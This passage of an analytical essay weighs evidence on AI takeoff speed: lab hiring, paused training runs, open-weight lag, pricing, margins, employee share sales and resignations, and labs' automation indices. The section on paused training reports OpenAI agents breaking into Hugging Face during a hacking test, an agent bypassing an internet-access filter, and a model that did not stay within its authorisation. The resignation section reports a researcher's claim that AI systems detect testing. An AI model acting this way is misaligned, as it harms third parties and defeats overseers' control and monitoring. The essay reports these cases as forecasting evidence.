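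A high share of AI-written code is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Once the share passes 90%, it also has little room to rise, even if AI is about to take over the rest of the engineers' work.

### Which hiring patterns would mean more

Between early 2025 and 2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical employees and from 21% to 14% of its technical workforce, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The company tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring grew. If the number of technical recruits also tripled, Anthropic would have hired as many juniors as before, because 9% is a third of 27%.

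Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company wants more experienced people because "the returns on intuition" have risen, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Anthropic's research on its coding tool only partly supports him. People with more expertise in a subject succeed more often with the tool, but the gap between intermediate and expert users is modest. This supports hiring fewer beginners but gives little reason to prefer the most senior candidates.

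Anthropic published the employment report less than a month before its stock market listing, and Bot Mutiny says that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the company's motives. A company selling AI has an interest in showing that AI changes workplaces. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees, which Anthropic attributes partly to the normal expansion of its business departments. In an April survey, about a third of machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI, compared with a fifth of software engineering managers. This may be the most useful figure for judging takeoff, because machine learning is closer to the work that could drive a software-only takeoff.

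A research staff that shrank while research sped up would be much stronger evidence, because it would suggest that AI was replacing researchers and not just helping them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of Anthropic's open jobs and 7% of OpenAI's in March 2026. These low shares don't show that either company was employing fewer researchers, because sales and related jobs had grown to around 30% of openings at both, which lowers the share of everything else. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, treats job adverts as statements of a laboratory's priorities. Adverts are an imprecise guide, though, because a single one can lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out.

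To recognise the stronger pattern, a forecaster would need the number of researchers, not their share of job adverts. They would also need a measure of progress other than lines of code, such as how much less computing power the laboratory needs to train an equally good model, and would have to rule out a shortage of money or many staff leaving for competitors. A growing research staff would be only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because AI might make researchers more valuable until very late.

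The adverts are more informative about how quickly AI is spreading to other companies. Jobs helping customers to use AI rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic in a year and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to use the products fully. OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 employees during 2026, nearly double its previous size, as it tried to sell more to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Laboratories would need fewer people to help customers if companies could adopt AI on their own. This suggests a slower impact takeoff, but is weak evidence about how fast capabilities will improve.

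The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They do not find that AI is displacing workers in general, and AI may not account for the whole gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, before AI could do much of this work, and companies that cut back often stop hiring beginners first. Semafor notes that many companies now give AI as their reason for layoffs and hiring freezes, but the US labour market is weak anyway, and efficiency gains from AI sound better to shareholders than falling sales. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would reflect how employers were using existing models and would be weak evidence of how quickly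 better ones will follow.

### Paused training and a shelved model

A laboratory that stops its own training runs or cancels a launch probably has a serious reason, because it gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. OpenAI did both in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

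On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

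The September pause would have slowed OpenAI's own research, because an AI researcher can't run experiments without tools. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was keeping GPT-6.1 Astra for research, as a laboratory that expected a fast takeoff might. That suspicion would have been reasonable for someone who knew only that OpenAI had shelved the model.

The incidents are enough to explain why OpenAI stopped, and they are evidence of danger rather than takeoff speed. An agent that ignores its limits and breaks into other companies' computers would be unsafe to release even if AI never improved again.

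A laboratory that expected a fast takeoff might be more or less willing to pause. If AI had already made research ten times as fast, a two-week pause would give up as much progress as 20 weeks used to bring, and a rival could use the time to get far ahead. But a laboratory that expected its next few models to improve very quickly would also have more reason to fix any problem with controlling them first. A pause is therefore weak evidence about speed, though it makes takeoff slightly slower if rivals don't use the time to overtake.

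Outside pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. The investigation can't have caused the August pause, which came first, although OpenAI might have expected politicians to take an interest. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it knew that another incident could bring lawsuits and regulation. It also had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it was giving up only the extra revenue from a newer version. The decision therefore cost less than it might appear, which makes pressure a more plausible part of the explanation.

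Laboratories may also talk about danger to influence governments. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis described Anthropic's Mythos model as a "warning shot" and said he had chosen his words to make governments act more urgently. A company gives something up when it stops a training run, so that is more convincing than an interview, but the public learns the reasons for stopping mostly from the company.

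How OpenAI ends a pause could help distinguish these explanations. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. If it waited until its models passed demanding tests, danger would be the more likely reason for the pause, while a restart soon after politicians lost interest would suggest political pressure. The best evidence that a laboratory expected a fast takeoff would be a decision to keep a model for its own research even though the model had passed its safety tests and customers were waiting for it.

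## Falling prices and the gap between leading and following models

When a laboratory does release its best model, competitors soon offer something similar for less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in November 2026, scored about as well as a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. If rivals keep catching up this quickly, AI models may be going through commoditisation, in which rival products become interchangeable and compete mainly on price.

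Cheaper tokens, thin profit margins and a short gap between the leader and its followers are different things, though people who discuss commoditisation often conflate them. A token is a word or part of a word, and laboratories charge for each one a model reads or writes. Tokens can get cheaper because chips and algorithms have improved, while the laboratory's profit margin stays the same. A laboratory with unique technology can still have thin margins if it sets low prices to win customers. And a laboratory only two months ahead can charge far more than its costs if customers badly want the best model. Of the three, only the gap is directly connected to takeoff speed.

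### An argument from the size of the lead

In a software-only takeoff, the leading laboratory would use its AI to speed up its research. Its followers have less capable AI, so their research would speed up less, and the lead should widen. But the lead seems to have stayed at a few months, which suggests that no such takeoff has begun.

As an illustration, suppose a leader is four months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research, and its followers carry on at their old speed. Over the next six months, the leader makes 12 months of progress at the old rate and the followers make six. Measured in progress at the old rate, its lead is now

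4 + 12 − 6 = 10 months

Published figures would not show a ten-month gap, however. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level) from the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level). The ten months are a forward-looking gap, while published estimates are usually backward-looking because calculating them requires no prediction.

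In the example, the backward-looking gap after six months is only five months. The followers have made six months' worth of progress since the leader sped up. The leader started four months' worth ahead and made the other two months' worth in its first month at double speed, so it reached the followers' current level five months ago.

| Months since the leader sped up | Forward-looking gap (months) | Backward-looking gap (months) |
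|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 |

The backward-looking gap doesn't change for four months, because the followers are still repeating progress that the leader made at its old speed. Smaller accelerations are even harder to see. If the leader's research became 20% faster instead of twice as fast, the backward-looking gap would be 5.3 months after a year.

If the followers' research also doubled in speed, the backward-looking gap would shrink to two months, because every laboratory would make the same progress in half the time. A shrinking gap can therefore occur during a fast takeoff if all the laboratories take part in it.

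### How far behind open-weight models are

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's study for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also covers hacking. Raschka uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

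| Period | Type of test | Backward-looking gap (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | 3 | Raschka |

Epoch calculated the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. An open-weight model could therefore count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the average gap rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the gap.

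AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also warns that the closed models of April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that open-weight models might not match them as quickly.

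Raschka counts the days between the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are low points, because the gap grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

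The gap has not come close to doubling on either kind of test, as it would if only the leader's research ran twice as fast for a year. This is reasonable evidence that no laboratory has had such an advantage and put the results into the models it sells, but it is hardly any evidence against a 20% advantage, because that would widen the gap by less than the difference between Epoch's two definitions of catching up.

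A better test would be whether one laboratory is pulling away from all the others, including those with closed models. In Epoch's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro took it in March. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index Raschka uses. The gaps between Epoch's scores are small relative to their uncertainty, but a laboratory with a strong self-improvement loop should not keep losing the lead.

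### Why the leader might not pull away

Faster research does not always mean faster progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the feedback loop of better AI doing more AI research against diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If improvements become harder to find as quickly as the leading developer's AI gets better at finding them, the developer's lead may not grow even though AI does much of the work. In that case, forecasters who saw a steady lead would be wrong to conclude that there is no feedback loop, but right to conclude that it is not producing a fast takeoff.

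Copying is a bigger problem for the argument, which assumes that followers get little benefit from the leader's AI. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9, and might take the lead without paying to develop the models in between. He asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

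Competitors can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. Whether or not distillation is the reason, it must be cheaper to follow than to lead, because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Z.ai's models were only months behind.

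The gap in months may therefore measure how long copying takes. If followers need four months to copy any new model, they will stay four months behind even if the leader's research doubles in speed, but the difference in capability will double. Epoch's average difference in scores rose from about 7 points in the period up to October 2025 to 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) in early 2026. That is far from doubling, though nobody knows whether a point on the index represents the same amount of research at every level.

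Laboratories also stay close in capability because they share suppliers and hire each other's staff. When a chip maker sells a better chip to several laboratories, all of them can train better models, and researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Both processes can happen even if AI is good at research.

The lead could also widen for reasons unrelated to self-improvement, so a wider gap alone would not prove that a takeoff had begun. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories have strengthened their defences against distillation.

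### What public comparisons miss

Benchmarks can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Once the best models get nearly every question right, further progress hardly raises their scores, so followers can catch up on the test without catching up in ability. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more, which would explain why their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

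If public tests always showed half the true gap, Epoch's four-month gap would be eight months. That alone would not show that the lead is widening, because a growing gap would still appear to grow on those tests. Saturated tests are a bigger problem for the argument that the lead is not widening, because they hide more of the leader's advantage as the leader improves.

Public releases could understate the gap between leading and following models even more if laboratories keep their best models for themselves. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, asked why Anthropic would not keep its best model six months ahead of what it sells if takeoff had begun. If Anthropic did that, an open-weight model four months behind its public models would be ten months behind its best one. If it kept releasing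 models at its usual pace while its internal research sped up, the gap between its public models and open-weight ones could stay at four months indefinitely.

Researchers seem to find this plausible. *AI Isn't Just Improving*, from the newsletter exploringchatgpt, relays that 17 out of 25 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for their own use. But a model that a laboratory withholds from customers is not necessarily speeding up its research. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI was not yet using Astra widely even inside the company, and OpenAI later shelved the next version for safety reasons.

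A steady gap between the leading and following public models is evidence against a fast takeoff only if laboratories release their best models fairly promptly. This evidence is weakest when forecasters most need it, because laboratories have more reason to withhold models that are more useful for research.

### Price per token and price per task

A lab can cut its price per token and still charge more for a completed task. Suppose a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens to solve a problem. Each solution then costs 50% more.

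AISI compared both kinds of price, using the rates that developers advertise. Running 100 million tokens through its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It then compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Models | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
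| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 |

Opus 4.5 was therefore about 71 times as expensive as DeepSeek's model per token, but 45 times as expensive for the same result. Opus 4.6 cost 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 per token and 2.5 times as much per solved task. These ratios can't be used to work out how many tokens each model needed, because the two comparisons come from different tests with different mixtures of reading and writing. They also leave out every task that the cheaper model could not reliably solve, and customers have most reason to pay for the leading model on those tasks.

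Businesses use cheaper models heavily. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, puts the cost of Kimi K3 at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and a third that of Claude Fable 5. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the tokens used by businesses rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. But customers who choose a service for comparing models may care more about price than most, and Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year during the same period. A company can still earn most of the revenue in such a market even if its competitors' models process most of the tokens.

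Forecasters should track the price of having AI do a fixed task. If that price starts to fall much faster, algorithms may be improving faster. But forecasters would first need to rule out cheaper chips and sellers accepting lower margins, since either can cut prices without better algorithms.

### Margins at OpenAI and Anthropic

In an interview, Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI used to lose money every time it served GPT-4 to a customer, even before counting research costs. He thought that by 2026 computing power cost $10–15 million a year per megawatt, while Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million in revenue from each megawatt serving customers. That would leave 70–80% of the revenue after paying for computing power. Elsewhere in the interview, he put the laboratories' current revenue at $30–40 million per megawatt, which would leave 50–75%.

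These are an analyst's estimates, but Anthropic's accounts are consistent with them. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue ran at $68 billion a year and its spending on computing power at nearly $40 billion. Dylan Patel says laboratories use about 40% of their computing power to serve customers. If that was true of Anthropic, serving customers cost it about $16 billion a year, leaving roughly three quarters of its revenue. The company still made an operating loss that quarter because its spending on research and other expenses exceeded the remainder.

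Margins on serving customers seem to have risen sharply while followers stayed only a few months behind. The best models have not become commodities, though the capabilities they had six months earlier may have. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A laboratory with followers this close has to keep releasing better models to protect its margins, so Dylan Patel expects revenue per megawatt to stall if safety concerns or regulation stop laboratories from selling their best models. Margins could then fall even while laboratories make rapid progress internally.

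Suppliers can also take the profits. Dylan Patel says SpaceX has sold computing power for $25–40 million per megawatt, well above the usual price, because it had data centres ready when laboratories were short of them. A laboratory that earned $50 million per megawatt and paid $40 million would keep only 20% of its revenue, even if no rival had caught up.

### Low profits and slow progress

Whether competition will wipe out AI profits is a separate question from how fast takeoff will be. Suppose takeoff, meaning the period in which AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, lasts one year, and competitors copy each new model within two months. Prices could stay close to the cost of computing power throughout, so customers would get nearly all the benefit and laboratories would earn little. If takeoff instead lasted 15 years and one laboratory had technology that nobody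 could copy, that laboratory could make enormous profits despite the slow progress.

If investors expect AI companies to earn little, forecasters can't tell from that alone whether those investors expect slow progress or fast progress with fierce competition. The same ambiguity affects Björkegren's results on bond yields.

Competition could still slow takeoff. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. If cheap rivals reduced those earnings, the two companies would have less to spend on experiments and larger training runs. This would affect a software-only takeoff less, but its researchers, human or AI, would still need computing power for experiments.

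A laboratory might also give up profits voluntarily. Dylan Patel thinks laboratories have recently been moving computing power from customers to research, and that they will do this more as AI gets better at improving itself. His evidence is that they kept adding computing power each month while their revenue stopped accelerating. But losing customers to a competitor would produce the same pattern. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each laboratory set aside for research before it knew how many customers it would have.

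## What employees do with their shares and careers, and what laboratories report

Employees who know how a laboratory divides its computing power often own shares in it. A few have bet on its plans in prediction markets, but most probably have far more money in their shares than they could win by betting. Many sell shares when they get the chance, although one might expect them to keep every share if they anticipated a takeoff that would make the company many times more valuable. Sceptics conclude that they don't believe what their employers say about AI.

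### Why a believer might sell

This argument assumes that employees want the highest average return. Most people also want to avoid losing nearly everything, especially when their salary depends on the same company. Economists often model this caution by assuming that a person maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means doubling their wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are.

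Suppose, for illustration, that an employee's entire wealth is $10 million of shares in her laboratory. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the shares will rise fivefold and a 40% chance that they will fall by 90%. If she keeps a fraction f of her wealth in the shares and holds the rest in cash, a rise multiplies her wealth by 1 + 4f and a fall multiplies it by 1 − 0.9f. She therefore chooses f to maximise

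0.6 × ln(1 + 4f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − 0.9f)

The maximum is where

2.4 ÷ (1 + 4f) = 0.36 ÷ (1 − 0.9f)

which gives f ≈ 0.57. She should sell about $4.3 million of her shares, even though she expects them to triple in value on average. If the shares fall, she will have $4.9 million instead of $1 million. If they rise, she will have about $33 million instead of $50 million.

She would keep everything only if she thought the chance of a fivefold rise was above 92%. The size of the rise matters much less. If the shares might rise 50-fold instead of fivefold, with the same 60% chance, she would still keep only about 66% of her wealth in them. A forecaster who knew what fraction she had sold could learn something about how likely she thought success was, but very little about how large she thought it would be. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the rise would take one year or ten.

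Some beliefs about takeoff give employees a reason to sell their shares. An employee who thinks AI might kill everyone by 2030, or make money useless, has good reason to sell now and buy a house.

### What employees have sold

In December 2024, OpenAI let about 400 current and former employees sell up to $10 million of shares each to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*. In a much larger sale in October 2025, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Fortune (2025) had reported before that sale that buyers including SoftBank and Thrive Capital would value the company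 at $500 billion.

The average seller in 2025 therefore received up to $11 million, which is enough to make someone rich whether or not takeoff happens. The 75 people at the limit account for about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. Some of them may have wanted to sell all their shares, but an employee with $70 million of shares who reasoned as in the example would also have sold about $30 million.

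The rules of the sale also affected its size. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, so many could sell for the first time since ChatGPT came out, which made a large sale likely whatever they thought about AI. OpenAI also tripled the limit from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request. Part of the increase since 2024 therefore reflects investor demand and is weak evidence of what employees believe.

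Anthropic arranged a similar sale in early 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan in February. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, outside investors would buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least a year. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so anyone who sold at the earlier price gave up shares that more than doubled in value within months. Sellers may have failed to foresee the rise, or they may have thought it quite likely and still wanted some cash.

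Both companies included former employees, who may know no more about the latest models than other outsiders. Forecasters would learn much more from the fraction of their shares that current researchers sold when they were free to sell all of them, and from how that fraction changed between sales. If researchers who had always sold half stopped selling, it would probably mean they had become more confident about the company. But they might be expecting a successful product or a stock market listing rather than a takeoff.

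### Leaving as a costly signal

Employees get richer by selling shares but can become much poorer by resigning. Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that people would be unlikely to make unless they held the belief the act suggests.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, a year before he published *AI 2027*. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. At the time, he gave about a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. His refusal is clear evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast was accurate. By April 2026, his median date for the automated coder, a milestone before AGI, was mid-2028.

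He also said he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. A person could leave for that reason whether they expected takeoff to last one year or ten.

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months there. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left with no shares because employees had to stay for six months before they owned any. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If he had stayed two more months, he would have been richer, but it would have been easier to dismiss his views as self-interested. Losing the shares also mattered less to him than it would have to a sceptic, because money is worth less to someone who thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

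Coxon's resignation post comes closer to a claim about speed than Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to transform any field overnight and that progress was not slowing down, according to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he also said the industry was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

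The danger of AI seems to have mattered to him at least as much as its speed. He told Mills that AI systems could detect when people were testing them, which made them harder to monitor. He thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere and had not seen the company compromise on it, but he believed no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who expected a ten-year takeoff could agree with all of that. His prediction for the end of 2027 is more useful to a forecaster than his resignation because people will be able to check it.

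### What the people who stay believe

Almost all of Coxon's colleagues stayed. That would be strong evidence against his views if people who agreed with him usually left, but they don't seem to. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, stayed even though he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

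Coxon's explanation is that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks. At Anthropic, he says, people understand them but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they think they should try to get there first. If he is right, an employee who expects a fast takeoff has a strong reason to stay.

The number of resignations is a poor guide to what employees think, because it also depends on how willing they are to resign. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has 2,000 researchers. If 5% of them expect a fast and dangerous takeoff, and one in 50 of those people resigns publicly each year, there will be two such resignations a year. If 50% expect such a takeoff but only one in 500 of them resigns publicly, there will also be two. Reporters are also more likely to cover the two who leave with a frightening warning than the hundreds who leave for better pay.

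Signing a public letter is a signal that requires less sacrifice, but many more people can send it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatories by September, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

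The letter is more relevant to takeoff speed than most of what employees say, because it is about AI doing AI research. The signatories presumably think automated research could become too fast for people to manage. But a person might want the means to slow it down even if they saw only a 5% chance of needing them.

The number of names is also hard to interpret. OpenAI alone planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year, so the signatories are probably a minority of the industry's staff. Colleagues who did not sign may disagree, distrust government, fear for their careers or never have read the letter. Signing alongside more than a thousand others was less risky than leaving alone, as Coxon did. An anonymous survey asking all researchers how long they expected takeoff to last would be far more informative.

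### What executives say

Amodei argued in an essay on 12 September that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. He urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Shortly before the essay, OpenAI told journalists that its latest model was AGI, according to Reporter.gr. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that AI agents advanced more slowly than he expected.

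These statements may not conflict. Zuckerberg was comparing progress with his own expectations, which may have been very high, and Meta's agents may be worse than Anthropic's. His remark deserves some weight because a company that spends so much on AI has little to gain from calling the technology disappointing. But if he was judging mainly by products that customers already use, he was describing AI's impact more than its capabilities.

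Executives can also sound less alarmed in public than in private. Coxon says that many of them choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, while telling colleagues about their fears. People outside the companies cannot easily check this, but if he is right, those who discount every warning as marketing will underestimate how worried the executives are.

### How laboratories measure their own automation

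Laboratories have begun to publish figures for how much AI research their AI does. Anthropic released its index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026). METR has since published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

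| Measure | Definition | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated research intern | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | Reached by September 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | The share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, using its own models | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
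| Productivity at Anthropic | How many times as much employees think they get done with AI | Employees, in informal polls | About 12 in October 2026 |
| Progress at Anthropic | How fast its models' benchmark scores have risen since October 2025, compared with before | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times as fast |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds a qualification about the intern: people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

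OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it announced the intern. Companies rarely give dates for two successive milestones, and the time between them is close to a forecast of takeoff speed. But the March 2028 date is only a target, and OpenAI itself will decide whether it has met that target.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

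A small improvement in AI could produce an explosive-looking jump like the one from under 1% to 26% in six months, because the scale has only six levels and many tasks can cross a boundary at once. If a quarter of all tasks went from 3.9 to 4.1 on a finer scale, the share that Claude leads would jump from zero to 25%, although AI had become only slightly better at those tasks. That jump would not show whether the next quarter of the work would take six months or six years.

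The share of work that Claude leads, like the share of code that AI writes, doesn't show how much faster research goes. People still have to supervise the tasks Claude leads, and Claude also helps with most of the others. Since Claude models made the ratings, an error in how they judge their own work could affect the whole index. A steady error would distort the trend less than the level, but newer models might rate tasks differently from older ones.

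Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development. This figure only covers how computing power was divided within research, so it can't show whether Anthropic is taking computing power away from customers to speed research up.

### Why people overestimate their own productivity

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told visiting METR researchers that they estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same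 amount.

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did some of their usual tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports. The trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, although its AI models are now too old to indicate whether today's models help. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of this difficulty and partly because of the survey's sample size and wording.

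An honest and careful employee could still give a misleading answer when asked how much more productive AI makes her, because the question has more than one meaning. Suppose that before AI, an engineer spends 36 hours a week on experiments and four hours drawing four charts. With AI, she draws 400 charts in the same four hours. Her new week's work would take 436 hours by hand instead of 40, so she could truthfully say that AI makes her 11 times as productive. But with AI, she could do her old week's work in just over 36 hours, which makes her only 1.1 times as productive. The true benefit depends on how useful the extra 396 charts are.

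Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to avoid such questions by inferring researchers' productivity from how much code they produce. If researchers spent half their time coding, and research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their output of both. Code output at Anthropic has grown far more than that. Either researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, such as running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the extra code is of little use. The more of the increase the first explanation accounts for, the more AI is speeding up research. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

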